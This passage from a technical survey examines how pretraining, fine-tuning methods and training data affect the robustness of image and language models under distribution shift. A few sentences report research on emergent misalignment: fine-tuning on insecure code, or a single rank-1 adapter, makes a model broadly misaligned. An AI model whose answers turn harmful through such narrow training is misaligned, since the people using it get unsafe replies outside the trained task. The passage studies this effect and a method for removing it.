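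### Tests on images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on real networks by altering ImageNet in four ways. Two of the changes created dataset bias. In one, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class and the rest had random tints, while all the test images had random tints. In the other, 500 classes were rare in training and common in testing. The remaining two changes required extrapolation, because one added tints only to the test data and the other turned images upside down only in the test data. Pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to the changes that required extrapolation, but close to zero effective robustness to those that created bias.

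Natural changes are harder to classify. The researchers trained a network to distinguish ImageNet photographs from the images in three changed test sets, then used it to find the images that could pass for ImageNet photographs. Only 162 of about 50,900 sketches and 588 of 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions passed. Pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the images that did not pass than on those that did, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Because so few images passed, this comparison is less certain than the one with artificial changes. On ImageNetV2, pretraining helped little with either group, perhaps because its photographs are harder rather than different in kind.

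The most practical result concerns hair colour in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. In it, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use a person's sex as a clue to their hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on its worst group among blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on the full dataset gave little effective robustness compared with training from scratch.

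They then fine-tuned CLIP on only 64 images, half of them photographs of women and half edited copies with the opposite hair colour. Everything but the hair stayed the same, so no other feature could predict the label. The resulting model had high accuracy and high effective robustness, and it extrapolated from women to men better than models trained from scratch. Networks trained from scratch on this kind of data were also robust, but they were less accurate even with many more examples. The researchers chose training settings using many such sets of 64, so the full procedure needed more than 64 images.

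Pretraining and correcting bias can also work together. On satellite images from later years, the researchers combined CLIP with a method that retrains the final layer on data balanced across regions. Used alone, the two methods mostly corrected different mistakes, and combining them gave the highest effective robustness.

### What the labels cost and what pretraining supplies

Description length offers a natural interpretation of these results. If two rules make the same predictions on all the fine-tuning data, correcting their errors takes the same number of bits, so a two-part code favours the rule that is shorter given the pretrained model. If one rule predicts the labels better, the number of bits it saves on corrections grows with the number of labels and eventually exceeds any fixed saving that pretraining gives the other rule.

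Suppose half of 100,000 CelebA photographs show women, and hats or poor light hide the hair in 5% of the photographs. Knowing the person's sex saves about 0.09 bits per label in those 5,000 photographs, or about 450 bits in total. A pretrained model that can already recognise sex may need far fewer bits than that to start using it. In the 64 edited images, knowing the person's sex saves no bits. Their labels contain at most 64 bits, so most of the information the model needs to recognise hair colour must come from elsewhere. CLIP started with a classifier built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so fine-tuning probably elicited an existing ability more than it taught a new one.

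The two-part code gives a more gradual boundary than the linear analysis, in which a handful of contradicting examples can be enough to remove the influence of the starting weights. In the code, a handful of labels supplies only a few bits, so pretraining still matters. Experiments fit the gradual boundary better. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted 90% of the training images according to their class and the rest at random, pretrained models showed some effective robustness, probably because they learned more from the few randomly tinted images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Tu and colleagues' finding that pretrained language models learn from rare counterexamples.

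A default can also be harmful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls, a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, while a network trained from scratch was not. If tennis balls started to appear in the test images, pretraining would make the model less robust.

Large language models show some of the same sensitivity to biased labels. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) tests models fine-tuned on mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents, with a spurious correlation in either 10% or 90% of the data. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%.

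Emergent misalignment is harder to explain with a linear classifier. Fine-tuning on insecure code changes a model's answers to unrelated questions, but training a linear classifier can't change its response to features that are absent from the data. In a real network, code and unrelated questions share internal features, so new labels for the code can change the model's default answers to the questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the effect as learning a spurious feature that happens to accompany the task. Its method removed all the measured misalignment from a 32-billion-weight coding model and kept 98% of the improvement on the task.

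### What counts as unseen data

To distinguish extrapolation from bias, we need to know what the fine-tuning data leave out. To claim that a model is robust to something new, we also need to know what the pretraining data contained, which is difficult when they cover much of the public web. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that broad pretraining makes many kinds of input more familiar, but that a model can also look robust simply because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. The same problem affects images. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that web collections already contain the blur and compression flaws that older robustness tests use.

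In the BOSS results, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a few Amazon reviews in its prompt scored 87.8% on Amazon reviews and 77.2% on DynaSent. A fully fine-tuned T5 model with 3 billion weights scored 90.6% and 51.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo appears far more robust, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of the datasets were new to it. A 2025 study of sentence pairs, *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, also found recent language models much more robust than models like BERT. Fine-tuning the recent models still raised their in-distribution accuracy but caused a large drop in their out-of-distribution accuracy.

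Searching the pretraining data for exact copies of test questions misses questions with the same content in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer, 2026) found such duplicates in the training data of the Olmo models for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for all of those in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Fine-tuning on duplicates raised accuracy by up to 22 points even on other questions from the same benchmark, but most of the gain did not carry over to related benchmarks. A model can therefore do well on questions it has never seen without having learned the more general skill.

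Someone who only wants to use a model may not care whether it extrapolates or has seen similar inputs before. The difference matters for the compression account, because storing many kinds of example is not the same as storing a rule that works on new kinds. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two:

- **Newer data.** *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares questions from 2023 with questions from after every tested model's knowledge cutoff. This ensures that the questions are new, but a model may fail because it lacks a recent fact, not because a rule it learned has stopped working.
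- **Controlled pretraining.** *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small language model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typos, then adds typos to the test stories. Here the change really is new, but the model is far simpler than the ones people use.
- **Monitoring in use.** *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures how users' prompts change after a model's release. This avoids having to define unseen data in advance, but it measures how far the prompts have moved, not whether pretraining already covered them.

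## Self-supervised and supervised pretraining compared on images

Pretrained language models usually differ from the models researchers compare them with in both training text and training objective, so it is hard to tell which matters. Images allow a cleaner test because researchers can use the same photographs with or without labels. For example, they can train one network to predict the labels of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs and another of the same design on the photographs alone. They then usually freeze the self-supervised network and train a linear classifier on its representation. If the two networks differ in how well they handle changed data, the choice of photographs can't be the reason.

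### What each objective rewards

SimCLR, a common form of contrastive training, works as follows:

1. Make two altered copies of every photograph in a batch, by random cropping, colour changes and blurring.
2. Have the network turn each copy into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
3. For each copy, measure how similar its vector is to those of all the other copies, and convert the similarities into probabilities of being its partner.
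4. Adjust the weights to make the true partner more probable.

The loss for one copy is

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))],

where s⁺ is the similarity to its partner and each s⁻ is the similarity to a copy of another photograph. When the temperature τ is low, the loss depends mostly on the wrong candidates that look most like the right one.

This objective rewards a network for keeping what the two copies share and other photographs lack, and for discarding what the alterations change. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) explains that if the alterations leave colour unchanged, a network can match many pairs by colour and learns less about the objects.

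In masked-image training, the network learns to fill in hidden squares of a picture. This rewards it for keeping any information that helps predict the missing pixels, including lighting, texture and lettering. The objective doesn't give objects, such as a dog, more weight than their background, such as the carpet under it.

Masked-pixel prediction and DINOv2 produce different representations even from the same data. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong et al., 2025) trained networks on 2 billion web images, some with masked-pixel prediction and others with DINOv2, which matches different views of an image. The networks trained with masked-pixel prediction were better at answering questions about charts and text in pictures, and worse at other kinds of question.

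Masked-pixel prediction is also closer than contrastive learning to compression in the sense used so far. Its squared error is, up to a constant and a scale factor, the number of bits needed to encode the missing pixels with a code that assumes Gaussian errors. A contrastive loss measures the number of bits needed to identify the partner among the candidates.

### When an easy feature displaces a useful one

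If each copy has 1,024 candidate partners, random guessing gives a loss of 10 bits, so training can reduce the loss by at most 10 bits, however much information the photographs contain. If each photograph is also stamped with a random number from 1 to 1,024 that appears on both copies, on average about one wrong candidate will have the same number. A network that uses the number can then reduce its loss by less than one more bit by using the picture itself.

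Chen, Luo and Li ran a similar experiment, storing the random number in extra colour channels that the alterations left unchanged. A few bits were enough to stop contrastive training from learning useful features of handwritten digits, and the effect was just as strong on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Using larger batches to solve this is impractical because the batch size would have to grow exponentially with the number of added bits.

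The extra bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a compact representation. We would expect this if the autoencoder's objective is closer to compression, because the network needs both the number and the picture to rebuild its input.

The easy feature can also be part of the picture. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits on a canvas and made one of them larger. They then tested how well a linear classifier could recognise digits of the smaller size from the network's representation:

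| Training | Both digits 20 pixels wide | Second digit 50 pixels | Second digit 60 pixels | Second digit 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| None | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, the trained network represents the small digit little better than an untrained network does. The trained network can find the matching image from the large digit alone, so representing the small one helps little.

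Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that better optimisation does not solve this problem. They assume that an image consists of several independent features, each spread evenly over its possible values, and that there are unlimited wrong candidates. Under these assumptions, a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it represents any one feature or discards it.

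They also trained 33 networks on artificial images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Networks with a lower contrastive loss made fewer errors in recognising colour but more in recognising shape and texture. Making the wrong candidates harder to rule out improved recognition of shape and texture but worsened recognition of colour. Their remedy changes the vectors during training to remove the features the network currently relies on, so that it has to learn others as well. This reduced the trade-off and improved results on photographs and medical images.

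As with the artificial languages described earlier, the pretraining loss alone doesn't show how useful a network will be for later tasks. These results are weaker evidence against the compression argument itself, because a network can reach a low contrastive loss without storing enough to reconstruct the image. Adding a reconstruction objective is an obvious remedy. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports that this has reduced the problem but takes too much computation for models as large as CLIP, which may have it too. Robinson and colleagues cite work in which a reconstruction objective preserved some features and damaged others.

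Rare groups are especially at risk of being represented poorly. Suppose most waterbirds in a collection appear on water and a few appear in forests. Two crops of a forest photograph may share more trees than bird, so a network can match them by the background and place the waterbird close to the land birds. Because such photographs are rare, recognising the bird in them would barely lower the average loss. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) shows theoretically that altering images to create training views can produce such false connections, which stop a model from predicting labels from the features that matter. Resampling the training data to balance the groups did not consistently help, but adjusting the views inside the network's representation improved results for minority groups without using group labels.

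### The same pictures with and without labels

Adding a self-supervised task to ordinary supervised training can make a network more robust. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 images and to predict whether each had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but they don't show whether it is upside down, so predicting rotation encourages the network to learn shape.

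The added rotation task raised accuracy on normal images from 94.7% to 95.5%, and accuracy on images with noise, blur, snow and other corruptions from 72.3% to 76.9%. The gain was 11.6 points for one kind of noise, but accuracy fell slightly on images with compression artifacts. The rotation task also helped when some of the training labels were wrong, cutting the average error from 27.4% to 21.8%.

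Since accuracy on normal images hardly changed, most of the gain on corrupted images probably reflects greater robustness. But training still used labels, so the experiment shows that adding self-supervision helps, not that replacing labels with it would be better. The network also processed rotated copies of every image, and this variety may account for part of the gain.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, more directly compared eight contrastive networks with 24 supervised ones. On twelve kinds of distortion, most of the contrastive networks did no better than the supervised ones. The exceptions were three versions of SimCLR, which were much more accurate on images with uniform noise, low contrast or only fine detail. SimCLR had been trained with strong colour changes and blurring, though not with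 those distortions. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether the benefit came from the colour changes and blurring or from the training objective.

They also tested whether networks make mistakes on the same images. If two networks each classify 80% of images correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 68% of images. If the actual figure is 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. Error consistency between supervised and contrastive networks was as high as between networks of the same kind, and much higher than between either kind and humans. Most networks of both kinds also classified images by texture when it conflicted with shape, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Removing the labels therefore did not make these networks rely on very different features.

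The clearest evidence of a difference comes from *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022). They used images that stack a digit on a photograph, like those in the earlier simplicity-bias experiment. In the training images, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a plane. They froze each trained network and fitted one linear classifier to images from this training set and another to images that paired digits and photographs at random. They then tested how well each classifier recognised the photograph in randomly paired images. The last column follows from the differences they report between the two classifiers.

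| Pretraining | Classifier fitted to random pairs | Classifier fitted to original pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (average of three methods) | 86.1% | 51.3% |
| Autoencoder (average of four methods) | 79.9% | 50.6% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 50.7% |

The supervised network had learned almost nothing that a linear classifier could use to tell cars from planes. The self-supervised networks had kept that information, which made the photograph easy to learn from unbiased labels. But when classifiers were fitted to the original pairs, where the digit also fitted the labels, they used the digit and did no better than guessing. Pretrained language models could likewise represent a feature without relying on it. Without the results from the random pairs, the self-supervised networks would have looked no more robust than the supervised one.

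This result seems to conflict with the evidence that contrastive training discards features. Shi and colleagues suggest that Robinson's group reached the opposite conclusion because Robinson's group did not allow for bias in the linear classifier. That can't explain the results with digits of different sizes, because Chen and colleagues fitted the linear classifiers to images with only one digit. The amount of information in the easy feature may matter more. Whether a digit is a 0 or a 1 gives only one bit of information for finding the right partner. When Chen and colleagues overlaid digits on ImageNet photographs, the contrastive networks became much worse at recognising the objects as the number of distinct digits grew.

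On more realistic data, the advantage of self-supervision was smaller or disappeared. With classifiers fitted to data from a new hospital, the self-supervised networks averaged 89.8% accuracy on its tissue slides, compared with 86.8% for the supervised network. On satellite images, Shi and colleagues measured accuracy in the region where each network did worst. The supervised network fell from 73.3% on the original data to 35.6% on the changed data, and the self-supervised ones fell from 38.7% to 29.6%. The supervised network was still more accurate after the change, though Shi and colleagues count the smaller drop as greater robustness. The autoencoders' accuracy fell least but was also the lowest, perhaps because they used much of their capacity on fine detail.

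### Larger self-supervised models

More recent self-supervised models handle changed images far better than earlier ones. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion weights to give matching outputs for different crops of an image and to predict a representation of hidden parts. They then froze the network, trained a linear classifier on its outputs for ImageNet, and tested it on changed versions of that dataset and on ObjectNet, which contains everyday objects photographed against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

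| Model | Pretraining data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Art and other renditions | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| Perception Encoder | Images and captions | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 80.2% |

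DINOv3 gains only 1.1 points over DINOv2 on ImageNet but 12.6 on ObjectNet, and nearly matches the models trained with captions. It also has the lowest error of these models on corrupted images. But it has about six times as many weights as DINOv2 and more training data, so we can't attribute the improvement to the objective.

In a smaller experiment, Siméoni and colleagues changed only the data. They selected training sets in different ways from about 17 billion Instagram images and gave each model the same short training.

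| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8% | 70.3% |
| Similar to images in chosen datasets | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| Balanced across visual categories found by clustering | 85.4% | 72.3% |
| Final mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% |

Choosing images that resembled existing datasets helped mostly on ImageNet, while balancing the collection helped mostly on ObjectNet. The choice of images can therefore affect robustness separately from ordinary accuracy, even with the same objective. Image selection can also bring in human judgement without labels. In the final mixture, 10% of the training batches consisted entirely of ImageNet photographs, which people had collected to represent particular classes.

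*Self-Soupervision* (2026) compared model soups made with and without extra self-supervised training on ImageNet. A model soup averages the weights of several versions of a model. Both soups scored 79.1% on normal images, but on corrupted images the self-supervised soup scored 32.3% and the supervised soup 30.9%. Self-supervised training on unlabelled corrupted images added about 3.5 points more. This fits the compression argument, since the unlabelled data shared more structure with the test, but it also means that the corruptions were no longer new to the model.

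### CLIP and the choice of images

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web, and the results seemed to show that a new kind of training could produce robustness. CLIP's training is contrastive, but it matches an image with its caption instead of matching two crops of the same image. CLIP can then classify a photograph without fine-tuning by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, whereas CLIP models lose about 6, and CLIP models also have high effective robustness on several other tests.

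CLIP is only partly self-supervised, because people wrote its training captions and the captions often name what is in the picture. Its training images also differ from ImageNet's. Any of these differences could explain its robustness, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested them separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. About 94% of these texts contained the name of the photograph's class. They trained some networks on the photographs with these texts as captions, and others on the same photographs with class labels. On most of the changed test sets, both groups showed the same relationship between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on the changed one, and neither came close to CLIP's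 effective robustness. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Their second experiment used a more varied collection of 15 million Flickr images. They pretrained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. They used the captions only to label the images by class.

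| Training on the 15 million images | ImageNet | Average on changed data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. Contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet had little or none, so the contrastive objective did not cause the robustness. The number of images did not cause it either, since earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its varied training images. Captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

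This is strong evidence that captions are not necessary for effective robustness. It is less conclusive about CLIP itself, because the models in these experiments were much less accurate than CLIP and trained on far less data. Fan and colleagues later compared the accuracy, but not the effective robustness, of models trained with and without captions on 2 billion images. The self-supervised models kept improving up to 7 billion weights, while the CLIP models mostly levelled off after 3 billion. The self-supervised models also caught up with CLIP at answering questions about pictures.

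Later studies of CLIP also find that training data matters, but its effect varies with the kind of visual change. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION followed one trend, while models trained on another source followed a different one. Neither source was best for every kind of change. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with identical designs but different training data. Their error rates ranged only from 6.3% to 9.5% on art and other renditions, but from 29.6% to 51.6% under the most severe corruptions. More data helped little unless it was carefully selected.

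Under the compression account, these results mean that the content of the unlabelled data matters at least as much as the method of compressing it. A network can't store structure that its training images lack, and web images include drawings, unusual angles and cluttered backgrounds that are rare in ImageNet. Some of CLIP's robustness may therefore come from training on pictures like those in the tests. The objective still matters, because the experiments with digits and random numbers show that it determines how much of the available structure the network keeps.

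## How fine-tuning can lose robustness, and whether smaller changes keep it

A pretrained network may have features that work well on data unlike the fine-tuning data, but fine-tuning can spoil them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, with training only the last layer. The comparison used good pretrained image networks, including CLIP, and ten test sets that differed from the fine-tuning data. In one test, the networks trained on sketches and then had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, they learned the class "bear" from black bears and sloth bears, and then had to recognise brown bears and polar bears.

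| Method | Average on familiar data | Average on changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then every weight | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better than last-layer training on familiar data but worse on eight of the ten changed test sets. The two exceptions were the close reproductions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Full fine-tuning fell furthest behind when networks were trained on sketches and tested on other kinds of picture, where it scored 55.5% and last-layer training scored 79.7%.

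### Feature distortion

In the linear classifier that Cohen-Wang and colleagues analysed, fine-tuning doesn't change the weights in any direction that the training inputs don't cover. Kumar and colleagues show why this causes problems in a two-layer network. The first layer computes features, and fine-tuning changes them for familiar kinds of input but not for unfamiliar ones. The last layer applies to every input, but training adjusts it to suit the changed features.

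Suppose the input is a pair of numbers, and the correct output is their sum. The first layer computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the last layer multiplies it by v. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so setting v = 1 would solve the task. But x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example, so gradient descent changes b₁ and v but never b₂. If the steps are very small, v² − b₁² stays constant, and training stops when v × b₁ = 1.

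| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct output is 1 in both cases. When v starts at the wrong value, training partly makes up for it by changing b₁, so v never reaches 1 and the network gets the unfamiliar input wrong. Training v alone always leads to the correct solution here.

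In practice, the last layer usually starts with random weights, because the new task has its own set of labels. The two-stage remedy trains the last layer first, with everything else frozen, and then the whole network. This is the last row of the example, where nothing is left to correct when the second stage begins. If the pretrained features are imperfect, the second stage can still improve them for the new task, which training the last layer alone can't do.

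The measurements only partly support this account. On the dataset that includes the bears, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of changed images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, whereas in the example the features of uncovered inputs don't move at all. The two-stage method moved both by about 0.001. Because this method removes the supposed cause, its success in the accuracy tests is better evidence for the explanation.

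Stopping full fine-tuning early didn't make it as accurate as last-layer training on the changed data. Full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and last-layer training 67.1%, even when Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on that data to choose the stopping point and learning rate. But the advantage of last-layer training depends on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the changed animal photographs and last-layer training scored 66%.

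Anguita and colleagues note that theories like this one mostly cover linear networks that favour the same solutions in the lazy and rich regimes, so they can't show how the choice of regime affects the result.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Networks that started from random weights never had much. In pretrained networks, it rose and then declined. By the end of training, it had vanished on the reproductions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, though some remained on ObjectNet and on art and other renditions.

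Effective robustness could fall even while the networks improved on both kinds of data, because their accuracy on changed data no longer exceeded what the usual trend would predict. This loss is milder than the one Kumar and colleagues found, where full fine-tuning gave lower accuracy on changed data than last-layer training did. Andreassen and colleagues also saw the milder loss when they trained only the last layer.

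At its peak during fine-tuning, one network pretrained on about 300 million images correctly classified a tenth of the ImageNet test images that every standard model got wrong. By the end of fine-tuning, its pattern of mistakes resembled that of the standard models.

Preserving a network's accuracy on its earlier task does not necessarily preserve its robustness on the new one. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet photographs into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. This distinction matters for the studies of forgetting discussed later.

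### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a remedy that needs no extra training. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, with the weights after it, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

They tested it on a large CLIP model. With α at 0.5, the results on ImageNet and five changed versions of it were as follows:

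| Model | ImageNet | Average on changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the first and third models | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model does better on both measures than either of the models it came from. The method also improved accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on six other changes in the data, including satellite images from other regions and video frames.

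When only the last layer differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tended to be more confident on changed data and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so each had more influence where it did better. This explanation doesn't directly apply to averaging every layer. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than guessing. A fine-tuned network seems to stay close enough to its starting point for averages of the two to work, but why these averages are more robust is an open question.

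Ordinary testing can easily miss the loss of robustness that averaging repairs. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates had ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies on changed data differed by as much as 8 points.

### Three measures of a small change

Averaging moves the weights halfway back to their pretrained values, but it doesn't shorten the description of the change. A receiver who already has CLIP can calculate the averaged model from a description of the fine-tuned one, and vice versa. The 8.3-point gain on changed data therefore can't come from using fewer bits.

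A change to a model can be small in at least three ways:

- **Few bits.** Someone who has the original model needs only a short description to rebuild the new one.
- **Small weight distance.** The new weights are close to the old ones, for instance when measured by the square root of the summed squared differences.
- **Small change in outputs.** The two models give similar probabilities to the same answers.

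The usual measure of a change in outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the number of extra bits needed to encode one model's answers using the other's probabilities. For the mismatched code in the earlier four-symbol example, it is 0.875 bits per symbol.

These measures can disagree completely:

| Change to a network | Bits | Weight distance | Change in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
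| Reverse the order of the neurons in a layer, with their connections | few | large | none |
| Reverse the sign of every weight in the last layer | few | large | large |
| Add a tiny random amount to every weight | many | small | small |
| Slightly alter one weight to which the outputs are very sensitive | few | small | large |

### Why a short change might preserve robustness, and why it might not

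The argument for short changes is that 200 bits are too few to specify new responses to many different kinds of input, so a 200-bit change has to work mostly by reusing features the pretrained model already has. If those features still work on changed data, the fine-tuned model should too. Full fine-tuning can encode billions of bits and can overwrite useful features to fit chance patterns in the training data.

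A change that takes few bits to describe can still do a lot of damage, because description length limits the number of possible changes but not the size of their effects. For example, reversing the sign of the last layer takes very few bits to describe and ruins a good classifier. As described earlier, a single rank-1 adapter can also make a model broadly misaligned.

A shortcut may also take only a few bits. In the example of cows and camels, a limit of 100 bits would rule out the 200-bit animal rule and allow the 50-bit background rule. We can expect small changes to preserve robustness only where pretraining has made the robust rule short enough to fit within the limit, so the argument depends on the reordering hypothesis.

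The CLIP results give limited support to the idea that smaller changes preserve robustness. Training only the last layer changes fewer than a million weights, compared with about 300 million for fine-tuning the whole image network, and its accuracy on changed data was four points higher than full fine-tuning's. But the averaged model did better still, even though it needs about as many bits as the fully fine-tuned one.

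### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

Reinforcement learning can work with very short updates, as Morris and colleagues found with 13 trained parameters. It also tends to change a model's outputs less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, then tested them on unrelated abilities. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had lost almost none of their older abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning had lost substantially more, especially when the new task was mathematics.

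To find out what predicts forgetting, researchers trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and measured how much worse the networks became at classifying images of clothing. The networks answered with a digit. Any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit, and likewise for odd, so there were many ways to get a perfect score.

| Measure of the change | Variation in forgetting explained |
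|---|---|
| KL divergence, encoding the original network's answers | 96% |
| KL divergence, encoding the new network's answers | 93% |
| Change in internal activity | 52–55% |
| Weight distance, measured in three ways | 34–58% |

The KL divergence was measured using only data from the new task. In the language models, it explained 71% of the variation. Description length was not one of the measures compared.

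A small example shows why reinforcement learning might change the outputs less. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives probability 0.50 to 4, 0.09 to 8, 0.01 to 0 and the remaining 0.40 to odd digits. If any even digit counts as correct, removing the odd digits and scaling up the rest makes every answer correct and keeps the relative probabilities of the even digits. Encoding the new answers with the old probabilities takes 0.74 extra bits. A network trained on labels to answer 0 for every even digit is just as accurate, but encoding its answers takes 6.6 extra bits. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the perfect solution closest to the original network.

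Reinforcement learning's advantage in reducing forgetting comes more from the answers the model trains on than from reinforcement learning itself. Training the model only on its own correct answers had much the same effect as full reinforcement learning. Supervised training on another model's correct and incorrect answers gave results like those of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used fully correct labels that the researchers had calculated to be as close as possible to the original network's outputs.

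Outputs could change little even when nearly all the weights changed. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning leaves most weights untouched, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to low-precision arithmetic, which rounded tiny changes away. At higher precision, nearly all the weights changed and performance was the same. A list of every weight change in such an update is very long, even if a much shorter update could do the same job.

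These experiments test whether a model keeps unrelated abilities. They don't test whether it performs well on a changed version of the new task, and the results from Andreassen and colleagues are a reason not to assume that a model that does the first will also do the second.

### New rules for a familiar task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested an 11-billion-weight Llama model on changed versions of the tasks it had trained on. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but the test instructions said they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

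| Task under the new rules | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

(The navigation figures are for single steps, not whole routes.)

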